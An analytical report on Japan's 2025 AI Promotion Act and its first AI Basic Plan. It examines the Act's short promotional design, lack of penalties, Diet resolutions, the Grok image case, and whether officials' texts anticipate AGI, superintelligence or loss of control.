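# Japan's AI Promotion Act and AI Basic Plans: what they assume about advanced AI

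## How Japan makes AI policy, and how to read a plan for its assumptions

Japan makes AI policy through a statute that promotes AI, a national plan that the Cabinet adopts under that statute, and voluntary guidelines for companies. The statute is Act No. 53 of 2025, here called the AI Promotion Act. Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed it on 28 May 2025, and it has been fully in force since 1 September 2025, according to the Cabinet Office briefing *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025). The Cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan in December 2025 and the second in July 2026.

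Over the same period, AI companies were forecasting machines that would soon match or surpass people at most mental work. Judging how far Japanese officials share that forecast takes care, because much of what laws and plans of this kind contain or leave out comes from a pattern much older than AI.

### Promotion laws, basic plans and Cabinet decisions

Some Japanese statutes set the direction for a policy field and leave the concrete rules to other laws. The best known have "basic law" in their titles. A one-page note from the land and transport ministry, MLIT's *「基本法」とは*, lists their usual contents as a purpose, principles, responsibilities, basic measures and a plan, often with a special body to run the policy. Such a law has the same formal force as any other statute, but it rarely affects anyone's rights or duties directly, and most of its provisions urge action or set out programmes.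 The Cabinet Office's *基本法と個別法の性格について* (2010), a paper for a council on disability policy, contrasts these statutes with "individual laws", which set concrete rights and duties and provide the means to enforce them.

Miyazaki (2017), in *「基本法類」の構造分析*, scored statutes to test whether "promotion laws" belong to the same family as basic laws. He gave each statute points for the standard elements and deducted points for penalties. Basic laws averaged about 25 points and promotion laws about 15, but 36 of the 49 promotion laws scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring basic law. He concluded that the word "promotion" in a title is usually enough to place a law in the family. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* puts the AI statute in that family too. Such laws seldom include licences or fines.

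Miyazaki reprints a Diet exchange from October 2014 about why a government would pass a law when a Cabinet decision is enough. The government had already created a headquarters for regional revival by Cabinet decision, and now wanted a law to create it again. Fumiki Sakurauchi, an opposition member, said officials had admitted that nothing in the bill needed a law. Shigeru Ishiba, the minister in charge, replied that a later Cabinet could abolish the headquarters without asking the Diet, whereas a body with a statutory basis had the consent of the people's representatives. Sakurauchi was not persuaded, since Cabinet decisions also outlive the governments that make them. Miyazaki thought Ishiba's legal argument a little strained but accepted his conclusion. On Ishiba's reasoning, much of what the AI Promotion Act adds is durability, because a new prime minister cannot drop the plan or the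 body that drafts it without asking the Diet.

The plan itself has a lower rank. Under Article 18 of the statute, whose full title is *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025, as translated on the government's Japanese Law Translation site), the AI Strategic Headquarters drafts the plan, and the Prime Minister seeks a Cabinet decision on the draft and then publishes the plan. Changes to the plan follow the same process.

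A Cabinet decision binds ministers because the constitution makes the Cabinet collectively responsible to the Diet. In answers to Diet committees, collected in the Cabinet Secretariat's *「閣内不一致」（閣内不統一）に関する国会答弁について*, government lawyers have explained that ministers may hold private views as politicians but follow the Cabinet's line in office. Their ministries follow them. The decision does not bind companies, because new duties for private parties need a statute, and it does not appropriate money, because the Diet votes the budget. It also does not bind a later Cabinet, which can adopt a new plan at any time; the second AI Basic Plan came less than seven months after the first.

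The Cabinet settles little of the substance of AI policy in its meetings. When it adopted the first plan on 23 December 2025, it met from 10:00 to 10:16 with 91 items on its agenda, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *閣議及び閣僚懇談会議事録* (2025).

### Who does what

The AI Strategic Headquarters drafts the plan and promotes its implementation. The Prime Minister chairs it, the Chief Cabinet Secretary and the minister for AI strategy are the deputies, and every other minister is a member. The same people therefore approve the draft in the Headquarters and adopt it in Cabinet a little later. The Headquarters can ask ministries, local governments and public corporations for documents and explanations.

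Its staff work falls to the secretariat for science, technology and innovation in the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates policy across ministries. That secretariat also prepared the bill. If one group of officials has shaped the wording of Japan's AI texts most, it is probably this one.

The Expert Panel on AI Strategy gives the government outside advice. The draft decision that set it up, the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会の設置について（案）* (2025), assigns it three subjects in particular: the plan, the government's guidelines on appropriate AI use, and the state's research into AI trends and harms. The Prime Minister appoints the members, who choose their own chair, and the panel can form working groups. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会 委員名簿* lists 16 members, with Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, as chair. Seven come from companies, including Sony, NEC and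 the AI start-up Sakana AI. Five are academics and two are partners in law firms. The other two are the head of an international AI expert centre in Tokyo and the director of the Japan AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI), which the government founded in 2024. The panel's April 2026 meeting lasted two hours, and the AI strategy minister, Kimi Onoda, attended, according to the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第４回） 議事概要* (2026). Arguments about what AI will be able to do are more likely to come up there than in a sixteen-minute Cabinet meeting.

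The ministries keep their own laws, budgets and clients. To coordinate them, the Headquarters created a council of senior officials on 12 September 2025, chaired by the AI strategy minister. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略推進会議の開催について* (2025) lists about forty member posts, including ones from the National Security Secretariat, the defence ministry, the Imperial Household Agency and the casino regulator. A text that so many offices must accept will tend towards wording none of them objects to, and a specific forecast about AI will usually draw an objection from at least one.

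### From the 2019 principles to a promotion law

In 2019, a government council of academics and business people wrote the Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, Japan's first national statement on AI ethics. It names three values (dignity, diversity and inclusion, sustainability) and seven principles, which cover human-centredness, education, privacy, security, fair competition, innovation, and fairness with accountability and transparency. The council thought AI was too loosely understood to define strictly and treated it as "highly complex information systems in general". It wanted to redesign Japanese society around AI, including schools and industrial structure, but described AI throughout as a tool, with people setting the goals and taking responsibility for the results. The council worried about over-dependence on AI, manipulation, biased data, and the concentration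 of AI resources in one country or a few companies. It favoured a "non-regulatory, non-binding framework" and expected the principles to be revised as the technology advanced.

ChatGPT's release in late 2022 brought AI to the Prime Minister's attention. Fumio Kishida announced a new AI Strategy Council on 9 May 2023 and told a group of young executives that the test would be whether government could keep up with how fast the field moved, according to Jiji Press' *AI戦略会議を新設 有識者・関係府省で* (2023). The council's advice fed into the government's yearly innovation strategy and economic policy guidelines, and into its positions on international rules. It had eight outside members, again under Matsuo, and all eight now sit on the Expert Panel. Five of the panel's members had already served on the 2019 council. The Cabinet Office's *AI 戦略会議 構成員名簿* also lists Sanae Takaichi as a government member. She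 was then science and technology minister, and was Prime Minister when the Cabinet adopted the first plan.

Later that May Japan hosted the G7 summit in Hiroshima, where the leaders of seven large democracies and the EU started the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of talks on common rules for generative AI. In October 2023 they published guiding principles and a code of conduct, both voluntary, for organisations that develop the most advanced systems. Developers who follow the code test their models before and after release, report incidents and publish what their systems can and cannot do. The code also lists risks for them to examine, including help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Japan had therefore endorsed a text about very capable AI well before it had its own AI law.

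For a few months in early 2024, a stricter law looked likely. In February, a working group in the AI project team of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) released an outline of a "Basic Law for the Promotion of Responsible AI". DLA Piper (2024) described its target as frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. According to PYMNTS's *Japan Considers Regulation of AI Developers*, the proposal would have required developers to arrange third-party safety checks, share risk information with the government and report regularly on compliance, with penalties for violations. The party had not agreed on which developers were large enough to be covered.

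The outline, which the Tokyo law firm Atsumi & Sakai (2024) called a private proposal by members of the project team, was never a government bill. The Liberal Democratic Party's own position was already milder in its *AI White Paper 2024* (2024), which proposed voluntary guidelines as the basis, with the state adding the "minimum necessary legal framework" for models with extremely high risks. The white paper also stated the ambition to make Japan the world's most AI-friendly country.

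That summer, a study group under the AI Strategy Council took up the question, with Matsuo as chair and the head of Japan AISI as deputy. The Cabinet Office's *「ＡＩ制度研究会」の設置について（案）* (2024) closed the group's meetings to the public in principle. The group's interim report, as Law.asia's *Roadmap for regulating artificial intelligence in Japan* summarises it, reserved legal regulation for problems that companies' voluntary efforts could not be expected to solve. By November 2024, officials were explaining a draft bill to the government's legal bureau. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（仮称）* (2024) shows a law devoted to promotion, with a strategy and a headquarters whose names were still blank.

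Kosterit (2025), in *Japan's AI Promotion Act*, attributes the change to a shift abroad, as major countries came to see strict rules as a brake on innovation, and to a fear of falling behind. The fear of falling behind fits the record better. The promotion bill was already in writing in November 2024, three months after the EU's AI Act entered into force and two months before the United States revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. Officials have cited Japan's slow development and use of AI, and public anxiety about its risks.

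### AGI, superintelligence and transformative AI

Three terms for very capable AI recur in the debate, and people often use them interchangeably. Two of them describe what a system can do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the word with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Masayoshi Son of the technology investor SoftBank calls it artificial superintelligence (ASI).

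Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did, whatever its design. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, brought the term into use in 2016. It let him leave open whether such AI would be general or resemble a human mind.

"Transformative AI" and "AGI" can refer to different systems. A collection of specialised systems for drug design, chip layout and factory robots might transform an economy without any of them being AGI. An AGI that cost more per hour than a skilled worker, or that could not legally be used in hospitals and courts, might change fairly little for years. The definition of AGI is also vague enough that two people can agree on everything a current model does and still disagree about whether it qualifies. This matters when reading policy, because a ministry worried about a shrinking workforce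 could plan for transformative change under the heading of automation without mentioning AGI.

### Five questions for an official text

The questions below were written for this report. No Japanese body has adopted them, and officials drafted the laws and plans for other purposes.

1. Does the text define AI by level of capability? A definition by function, such as "software that makes predictions", covers a spam filter and a superintelligence alike. A separate category for the most capable models counts as a yes.
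2. Does it date or describe future capabilities? "AI will continue to advance" commits nobody to anything. A sentence about systems that run whole research projects unsupervised by 2030 would be a forecast, and time could prove it wrong.
3. Does it name risks that only very capable AI poses? Privacy breaches, copyright infringement and deepfakes need no great capability. Loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop a system, does.
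4. Does any duty begin at a capability threshold? The EU's AI Act gives an idea of the form: it presumes "systemic risk" in general-purpose models above a set amount of training computation, and their providers take on extra duties. Computation is only a stand-in for capability, but it can be measured in advance.
5. Do the money, staff and economic projections fit large change? If officials expected machines to do most office work within ten years, their labour forecasts, tax estimates and training budgets ought to look unusual.

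The last two deserve more weight than the others, because a duty or a budget line requires someone to act or spend, while a paragraph about the future commits the government to almost nothing. They can still mislead. Ministries budget by the year and forecast cautiously out of habit, and a large sum for computing may reflect rivalry with other countries more than any belief about AGI.

If a plan doesn't mention AGI, that alone is weak evidence that officials don't expect it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that officials who expect AGI within ten years would still leave it out of a plan 70 per cent of the time, because the word is contested or forty offices have to agree, and that officials who don't expect it would leave it out 90 per cent of the time. A reader who started at even odds and found no mention of AGI should then put the chance that officials don't expect it at only about 56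 per cent. Several answers that point the same way are stronger evidence, but not as strong as the same number of independent answers would be, because the same few officials are behind all of them.

A single reference to AGI can also mislead, because panel members, ministries and companies all try to get phrases into a draft. The reference may be there only because one person kept pushing for it.

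## The AI Promotion Act of 2025

The AI Promotion Act has only 28 articles in four chapters, most of which set tasks for the government. Clifford Chance's *Japan's Inaugural AI Regulations* (2025), a law firm's note on the bill, called it "unexpectedly short and abstract". The drafters would most likely have provided for very capable AI in the definition, the list of harms, the duties of companies or the review clause, but none of these contains a level of capability or a date.

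### From the interim report to full force

The government's study group on AI rules began work on 2 August 2024 and published a draft of its interim report on 26 December, according to Nishimura & Asahi's *AI新法を読み解く* (2025). The public then had four weeks to comment. The Cabinet Office counted 4,557 comments, of which 4,217 came from 1,868 individuals and the rest from 38 companies and associations. The associations included groups representing newspaper publishers, record companies, animators and consumer advisers.

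Officials had settled on the basic design before the consultation opened. A Cabinet Office paper sent to the government's legal bureau in November 2024 already had the same main parts as the final Act. By January the Cabinet Office was taking the bureau through the bill article by article, including separate articles on the responsibilities of research bodies, businesses and citizens. Comments may have changed some of the wording, but they came late for a debate over whether Japan should have a promotion law or a regulatory one.

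The AI Strategy Council and the AI Policy Study Group completed the report at a half-hour joint meeting on 4 February 2025 (*AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨*, 2025). In *Japan Shifting AI Strategy* (2025), the legal scholar Hiroki Habuka read the report as a turn towards light-touch regulation, a year after significant new AI rules had seemed imminent in the major developed economies. The Cabinet approved the bill on 28 February.

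In its summary of the bill, the Cabinet Office gave two reasons for a new law. The first was that Japan lagged in AI investment and use. Private investment in AI in 2023 was about $0.7 billion, twelfth in the world, compared with $67.2 billion in the United States, and 9 per cent of people in Japan used generative AI, compared with 46 per cent of Americans. The second was public unease. In a KPMG survey, only 13 per cent of Japanese respondents thought existing rules were enough to make AI safe to use, and 77 per cent thought AI needed regulation, a larger share than in the United States, Germany or China. The summary's case for the law relied on conditions at the time. It included no projection of what AI would be able to do later and depended little on whether AI would keep improving.

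The bill had support beyond the governing Liberal Democrats and Komeito. Two opposition parties, the Constitutional Democrats and Nippon Ishin, also voted for it in the lower house's Cabinet Committee on 18 April, according to Japan Press Weekly's *JCP Shiokawa calls for banning military use of AI* (2025). The Communists and Reiwa Shinsengumi voted against it. The full lower house passed the bill on 24 April, as Baker McKenzie noted, and the upper house passed it on 28 May, according to The Japan News' *Japan’s House of Councillors passes AI promotion bill* (2025).

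The Communists objected to the bill over military use of AI. Tetsuya Shiokawa argued in the lower-house committee that the state should prohibit it. In the upper-house committee, Satoshi Inoue demanded that the bill itself contain a ban and cited a February speech by the chief of staff of the Ground Self-Defense Force, according to Japan Press Weekly's *JCP Inoue calls for ban on military use of AI* (2025). Their objection had some basis in the text, since Article 3 describes AI as important for national security and no article excludes military applications.

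The government promulgated the Act on 4 June 2025, and most of it took effect that day. The chapters on the AI Basic Plan and the AI Strategic Headquarters took effect on 1 September. Minoru Kiuchi, the first minister in charge, promised to produce the plan and a set of guidelines "by this winter", according to JST's *AI Strategic Headquarters launched with Minoru Kiuchi in charge* (2025).

### A definition with no level of capability

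Article 2 defines "artificial intelligence-related technology" in two parts. In the English text on Japanese Law Translation, the first part covers technology needed to substitute, by artificial means, for human cognition, inference and judgement. The second covers information-processing systems that use such technology to process an input and output the result. The definition does not depend on how well a system performs, how many kinds of task it can handle or how far it acts without supervision.

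A system only has to replace a single act of judgement to meet the Act's definition, so the definition covers both a program that reads handwritten postcodes and a system that could run a research laboratory by itself. The wording can be mistaken at first for a description of AGI because it uses human mental abilities as the reference point.

The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the drafters did not adopt the OECD's definition, which inspired the EU's, and suggests that they wanted a definition that would last. It probably will, since the Diet would not need to amend Article 2 to bring a far more capable model under the Act. But the Act does not divide AI into classes, so such a model would have the same status as a hobbyist's image classifier. By contrast, South Korea's AI law, passed in December 2024, attaches duties to "high-impact" systems in fields such as health care and energy, and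 the EU's has separate rules for general-purpose models.

Article 3 sets out the Act's principles. Policy is to preserve Japan's ability to research and develop AI, make its AI industries more competitive, and cover every stage from basic research to everyday use. Japan is also to "play a leading role" in international cooperation. One paragraph of the article covers harms, listing crime, leaks of personal information, copyright infringement and, more generally, other damage to people's peaceful daily lives, rights and interests. It prescribes transparency in development and use, along with "other necessary measures".

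Under that paragraph, the harms follow if people develop or use AI "for wrong purposes or in inappropriate methods", so the person at fault is always either a wrongdoer or careless. This does not easily cover a developer that trained a model with good intentions and accepted methods but then could not control it. A lawyer could argue that any method with that outcome was inappropriate, and the general category of harm is wide enough to cover almost anything. Still, the drafters chose three examples that were already familiar in 2025, none of which requires a very capable system.

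In July 2025, Kiuchi gave a longer list of risks in Cabinet Office slides on science policy: more sophisticated crime, leaks, cyberattacks, disinformation, effects on jobs, copyright infringement and effects on education. His list of benefits reveals more about what officials expected. AI would take over part of the work in enquiries, inspection and monitoring, while people concentrated on creative tasks. It would search literature, summarise, translate and draft. The list also includes new drugs and materials, disaster prediction and measures against pandemics. Leaving routine work to AI and creative work to people fits a forecast of AI as a capable assistant, but that division would not hold if AI were better than people at creative work.

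### Duties to endeavour and to cooperate

Chapter I gives responsibilities to nearly everyone in Japan, in slightly different words. Under Article 6, universities and other research bodies are to "endeavor" to carry out AI research, spread the results, train specialists and cooperate with government policy. The state must respect the independence of university researchers. Under Article 8, citizens are to endeavor to deepen their understanding of and interest in AI, and to cooperate with government policy.

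Japanese statutes contain many such duties to endeavour (*doryoku gimu*). The Diet uses them to state what it thinks people should try to do, and a person who makes little effort normally faces no legal consequence.

Article 7, on businesses, is worded more strongly. It applies to anyone who develops or provides AI products or services, or who uses AI in a business. They are to endeavour to use AI actively to become more efficient and create new industries, and they "must cooperate" with national and local measures. The Future of Privacy Forum writes that businesses must "endeavor to cooperate", but the statute uses that wording for universities. In the Cabinet Office's official Japanese summary, as in the statute, businesses must cooperate.

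In practice the difference is smaller than it looks. Article 7 doesn't specify what cooperation consists of, so a company can hardly breach it until the government asks for something specific, and even then the Act imposes no penalty. The more substantive half of Article 7 concerns using more AI. On a literal reading, a cautious bank that kept AI out of its lending decisions would be making less of the required effort than one that adopted it quickly, although the duty is subject to the principles in Article 3, including the one on proper use.

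### Guidelines, the plan and the review clause

Chapter II lists what the state must do. Articles 11 and 12 cover research support and shared access to large computing facilities and data sets, and Articles 14 and 15 cover specialists and public education. Articles 13 and 16 relate to risk. Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines on appropriate development and use "in accordance with the purport of the international norms". Article 16, on research and advice, is the nearest thing in the Act to a supervisory power.

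Kiuchi's slides identify those norms as the Hiroshima AI Process. The Hiroshima code of conduct covers dangers that the Act omits, such as help with biological weapons and models that copy themselves, so Article 13 gave officials a way to bring risks from very capable AI into Japanese policy without putting them into the statute. The government issued the guidelines in December 2025. They are not legally binding, since no article makes compliance compulsory. Officials have also based other voluntary texts on the Act. For example, the Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency*, for generative AI businesses, draws on the "spirit" of the Act and uses the stewardship codes of corporate governance as a reference.

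Article 18 requires an AI Basic Plan that sets out the basic policy, the measures the government should take, and anything else needed to carry them out. The article sets no time horizon for the plan and no interval for revising it, whereas South Korea's science ministry must produce a plan every three years. It also doesn't require an assessment of where the technology is going, so any forecast in a plan is optional.

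Articles 19 to 28 set up the AI Strategic Headquarters, whose main power to request documents covers only public bodies and public corporations. A weaker provision, Article 25(2), lets it ask anyone else, including private companies, for cooperation when it finds this "particularly necessary", but a developer could decline. No official can use the Act to compel a company to hand over test results, report an accident or let inspectors examine a model.

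The Act's supplementary provisions require the government to review how the Act is working, in light of international trends in AI policy and "other social and economic changes", and then take whatever measures it finds necessary. They set no deadline, so the government decides when to conduct the review. A sharp advance in AI capability could count as such a change, or as the cause of one, but the review clause doesn't specifically mention one.

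### When a company ignores advice

Under Article 16, the state collects information on AI trends in Japan and abroad. It analyses cases where wrongful or inappropriate development or use of AI has infringed people's rights and interests, and considers countermeasures. Based on the results, it gives "guidance, advice" and information to research bodies, businesses and others, or takes "other necessary measures".

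If a company does not act on guidance, the AI Promotion Act does not allow officials to fine it, order it to change its product or suspend its service. They can repeat the guidance, talk to the company's government customers or consult foreign regulators. If the conduct is also a crime or a breach of data protection or copyright law, the authorities responsible for those laws can act under them. The Diet can also pass a new law. Japan's general statute on administrative procedure likewise treats guidance as a request for voluntary cooperation and forbids officials to treat anyone worse for declining.

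The Act does not give the government power to publish a company's name, although some commentators think the government can do so. The Future of Privacy Forum describes this as "name and shame" enforcement, citing Japanese news reports that the government would probably have such authority in serious cases. Japanese statutes that provide for naming usually do so expressly and at a fixed point in a procedure. Under the Equal Employment Opportunity Act, for example, the labour minister may publish the fact that an employer has ignored a formal recommendation. Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act does not provide for a formal recommendation or any step after one.

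Official summaries leave a little room for reading the Act as allowing officials to name companies. The English version, Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion*, lists "guidance, advice and announcement to business operators and citizens", and "announcement" could suggest publicity. But the Japanese summary and Kiuchi's slides both use *jōhō teikyō*, "provision of information", so the English word looks like a loose translation. Providing information to the public could well include warning that a particular service produces harmful output, and such a warning would have to identify the service. Publishing a company's name to punish it for ignoring advice is harder to justify, given the rule against penalising refusal. Officials can therefore probably name a company in some circumstances, but their legal basis for doing so is much weaker than the phrase "name and shame"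 suggests.

### What the Diet asked for

Members of both houses noticed the gap, and each house's Cabinet Committee attached a supplementary resolution to the bill. Such resolutions list requests to the government about how to apply a law. They have no legal force, but ministers customarily promise to respect them.

The Cabinet Office site reproduces the resolutions from both houses. In the ninth of the lower-house resolution's fifteen items, the committee told the government not to burden companies with heavy disclosure demands, and also to study "effective measures" against businesses that ignore guidance on matters that may carry serious risk. In its twenty-item resolution, the upper-house committee dropped the reference to serious risk and added overseas companies, which matters because, as both committees observed, most generative AI services in Japan are foreign. It also wanted a system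 for detecting accidents early. The committees' requests for a study of effective measures suggest that the Act did not already contain an effective sanction.

Neither resolution uses the terms AGI, superintelligence or loss of control. The closest reference is in the first item of each, which calls for research on "AI alignment", meaning work to make AI act in line with human ethics, values and purposes. Researchers who worry about superintelligence use the same term for their central problem, but it applies equally to stopping a present-day chatbot from insulting its users, and the committees placed it beside human dignity and the 2019 principles. Its use shows that the vocabulary of AI safety had reached the Diet, but is weak evidence that members had very powerful systems in mind.

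Both resolutions also describe AI as advancing at an accelerating pace, and therefore call for constant review of the Act, the plan and the guidelines. The Act itself contains no statement about progress as strong as this, although the committees did not describe where the acceleration might lead.

They held that if new risks materialised that existing laws and guidelines could not easily handle, the government should consider rules whose strictness depended on the degree of risk. The Japanese verb translated here as "materialised", *kenzaika*, means to come into the open. Waiting for that is reasonable with deepfakes or biased hiring software, because early cases do limited damage and regulators can learn from them. It is much less suitable for loss of control, where the first serious case might be hard to reverse.

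The upper-house committee also addressed employment, which the lower house had left out. It noted concern that AI would replace jobs and widen economic inequality, and asked for retraining, support for new industries, and an analysis of the effects on employment and industrial structure. Elsewhere in its resolution, it warned against using efficiency as an excuse for easy staff cuts. Retraining is a sensible answer if AI removes some jobs and creates others that people are needed for. It would help less if AI could soon do the new jobs too, and the resolution makes no provision for that.

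### The Grok images

On 16 January 2026, four and a half months after the Act came fully into force, the government raised the possibility of using it against a foreign company. Users of Grok, the AI service on Elon Musk's platform X, had been making fake sexual images of real people, and several governments had opened investigations. Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, told reporters that the Cabinet Office had asked X Corp. to make improvements immediately. The company had not responded, according to Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026), and Onoda said the government would examine "all possible options, including legal measures" if nothing changed.

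The request seems to have come before any formal use of Article 16. Bernama, Malaysia's national news agency, reported that the government might issue guidance under the AI law if it saw no improvement, which implies that it had not yet done so. The case still fits Article 16 well, because the images infringed people's rights, the cause was misuse, and X is a business that provides an AI service. The next step would have been, at most, a second, more formal request.

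Onoda had also named the company at a press conference and said that it had not replied. Onoda had no formal power to name companies and did this before any guidance was issued. The company was therefore already under whatever reputational pressure the Act depends on, and by that date it still had not replied.

Six months later, X Corp. faced firmer action under a different statute. On 24 July 2026, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications took formal steps against X Corp., Google and three other entities for failing to publish information that the Information Distribution Platform Act requires of large online platforms. The ministry's *Recommendations, etc. Concerning Violations of the Publication Obligations Stipulated in Article 28* (2026) cites separate articles for the duty to publish, the power to demand reports and the power to issue recommendations. The violations were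 unrelated to Grok's images, but the notice shows what the Diet puts into law when it wants a ministry to supervise companies. The AI Promotion Act has no equivalent of any of these three provisions.

### The dispute over a law without penalties

Supporters of the Act's approach argue that because nobody knows what AI will be doing in three years, detailed rules written today will probably cover the wrong things, and companies will spend money complying with them anyway. In CSIS's *Unpacking Japan’s AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka*, Habuka describes the alternative as "agile" governance, in which government, companies and others adjust guidance together and the state avoids "command and control". Officials add that existing laws still apply to AI. Their summary of the bill presents it as an addition to the criminal code and industry-specific laws, which do carry penalties.

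Critics doubted that this would stop abuse. In a March 2025 editorial, published in English as The Japan News' *AI Bill* (2025), the Yomiuri newspaper acknowledged that the government had moved away from its earlier reluctance to legislate, but thought it was still putting development first. The paper wanted the parties to consider revising the bill to make it more effective. Public opinion was arguably on the paper's side, since 77 per cent wanted regulation. The government had cited that figure as a reason for the law, although the law it proposed regulates almost nothing.

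The usual reply to critics who call the Act toothless is that companies will comply to protect their reputations, even without fines. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that being publicly identified as irresponsible may be a powerful deterrent for companies in Japan. That is plausible for a Japanese bank or electronics maker, which depends on domestic customers and deals with the same ministries year after year. It is less convincing for a foreign developer with most of its users outside Japan, and foreign developers make most of the leading models.

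Adding fines to the Japanese Act as it stands would change very little, because the Act places no specific duty on developers that a fine could enforce. South Korea's law does include fines, but the maximum is 30 million won (about $21,000), which is negligible for a large AI company. The Korean ministry's powers to investigate and to order corrections probably matter more.

Uncertainty about AI is a good reason to avoid detailed rules, but it doesn't explain why the state should lack the power to require information from companies. A government that expects to adjust its policy as AI advances needs to know early what the newest models can do and where they have failed. Requiring the largest developers to report test results and serious incidents would have provided that information without setting any technical standard. Under Article 16, officials must study the technology using whatever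 companies publish or choose to share.

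## The first AI Basic Plan, December 2025

The AI Promotion Act let officials decide whether to include a forecast of AI's development in the AI Basic Plan. The first plan, which is fifteen pages long in Japanese and subtitled "Japan Rebooted" through "Trustworthy AI", does not include one. Readers have to infer officials' expectations from the problems they hoped AI would solve, the risks they listed, and the wording they changed between drafts.

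Drafting the plan took about three months. The Cabinet Office presented a first outline to the Expert Panel on AI Strategy in September 2025, and the panel debated it again on 4 November. The public had a week to comment later in November. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, the AI Strategic Headquarters approved the text without changes in a ten-minute meeting on 19 December. The Cabinet adopted it on 23 December.

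### From using AI to building it

The Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025, provisional English translation) opens its first chapter with a complaint that officials had already used to justify the AI Promotion Act, that Japan uses and builds too little AI. It adds that even some smaller economies are now ahead. The plan treats weak use and weak development as one problem, on the grounds that basic research and practical use are closely linked in AI, so a country that seldom uses AI will struggle to build it.

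The Basic Plan's remedy is a cycle in which workplaces across Japan apply AI to their own problems, collect data from the experience, and share it with other organisations. Developers use the data to make better AI, which more people then want to use. The plan calls the result "trustworthy AI" and argues that Japan can compete in it despite starting late. It argues that investors had begun to care less about how much money was going into foundation models (the large general models that other products run on) and more about applications for a particular industry or task. Japan has a very broad range of industries to build such applications for, and a reputation for reliability.

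The plan does not formally define "trustworthy AI". The closest passage mentions transparency, fairness and safety, and explains that they matter because people who are anxious about AI won't try it, and the loop can't start without users. The plan therefore gives risk control an economic purpose. That is a good reason to deal with fraud and faulty output, which put people off, but a poor guide to dangers that are some years away and worry few customers.

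Chapter 2 sets out three principles and four policies. The principles are to promote innovation while mitigating risks, to respond in an agile way by repeatedly planning, checking and adjusting, and to run domestic and foreign AI policy together.

- "Adopt AI" covers use, beginning with the government's own staff.
- "Create AI" covers domestic development, including chips, data centres, models and applications.
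- "Enhance AI Trustworthiness" covers guidelines, international rules and safety evaluation, including a doubling of staff at Japan AISI.
- "Collaborate with AI" covers jobs, education, legal liability and the structure of industry.

Data is probably the weakest part of the loop. In *Trustworthy AI Is the Goal in the Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan*, written for the Daiwa Institute of Research, Tanabe (2026) approved of the plan's direction but doubted that Japan had the "high-quality data" its drafters rely on. Hospitals and research bodies have public institutions to organise their data, but manufacturers and other companies are slow to share theirs, and many small firms have barely digitised. Tanabe also thought Japan might lack the computing power and private investment needed to keep developing competitive models. By April 2026, a Cabinet Office paper for the plan's revision had acknowledged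 that workplaces regard preparing data as a burden and that earlier data strategies had not succeeded.

Tanabe also compared "trustworthy AI" with the OECD's AI principles and found a strong emphasis on human-centred values, fairness, robustness and safety. The United States and the EU have different priorities, so Japan will find it hard to get them to agree on common tests of trustworthiness. This assessment, like the plan, is mostly about whether Japan can carry out the strategy, and doesn't address whether the strategy would still make sense if AI became much more capable.

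That depends on what general models can learn by themselves. If a future model could learn a factory's methods from its manuals and a few days of video, Japanese factory data and the specialised applications would lose much of their value. But private data could also become more valuable, because once every company can rent the same excellent model, that data may be the one thing a company's competitors can't get. The plan takes no position on this, although much of its case for Japan depends on the second possibility.

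### "The most AI-friendly country in the world"

The plan's best-known phrase began as a party slogan. It dates back at least to 11 April 2024, when the LDP's AI project team published *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024* (2024), a white paper subtitled *Sekai-ichi AI furendorī na kuni e*, "towards the world's most AI-friendly country". The team meant the country that understands AI best and makes it easiest to research, develop and put into practice.

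By 2025 the government had adopted the aim, but without the English loanword. The Cabinet Office's summary of the AI Promotion Act ends with the goal of becoming the country where AI is easiest to develop and use. A chapter title in the September outline used the same wording with "in the world" added, and the December plan kept it. The law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune translates it accurately as "the easiest place in the world to develop and deploy AI". The government's own translators chose "the most AI-friendly country in the world", which is closer to the party's 2024 slogan than to the Japanese text the Cabinet adopted. The draft of the second plan drops the phrase from the chapter title.

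The Japanese wording of the goal is about conditions for companies and users, such as rules, data and computing power. A government could pursue this goal whether it expected AI to stall or to surpass people within five years, so the slogan is almost no evidence of how capable the government expects AI to become.

In the safety chapter of the party's white paper, the project team noted warnings from experts around the world that AGI might one day arrive, that people might then be unable to control AI, and that the results could be destructive. The team had heard some of these warnings first-hand in March 2024, when it held a session on government policy for advanced AI systems. The speakers were Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist known for such warnings, and Yutaka Matsuo, who now chairs the Expert Panel. The Cabinet's plan took the slogan from the party's paper but left out the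 warning, although people close to the drafting had met the argument about loss of control well over a year earlier.

### Agents, robots and the missing word

The Japanese original that the Headquarters approved and the Cabinet Office published does not contain 汎用人工知能 (artificial general intelligence), the abbreviation AGI or 超知能 (superintelligence). It also does not mention loss of control. The nearest phrase, "control functions of AI", appears in an item on disinformation, with a footnote that gives watermarks and tools for checking authenticity as examples.

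The English translation omits insecurity about jobs and the economy (雇用・経済不安) from the plan's list of risks, so someone reading only the English would think officials were slightly less worried about employment than they were. Both versions sort risks into technical, social and national security risks. Technical risks include misjudgement, inappropriate output and hallucination, in which a model presents invented information as fact. Social risks include bias, crime, excessive dependence, infringement of privacy and intellectual property, environmental burdens and disinformation.

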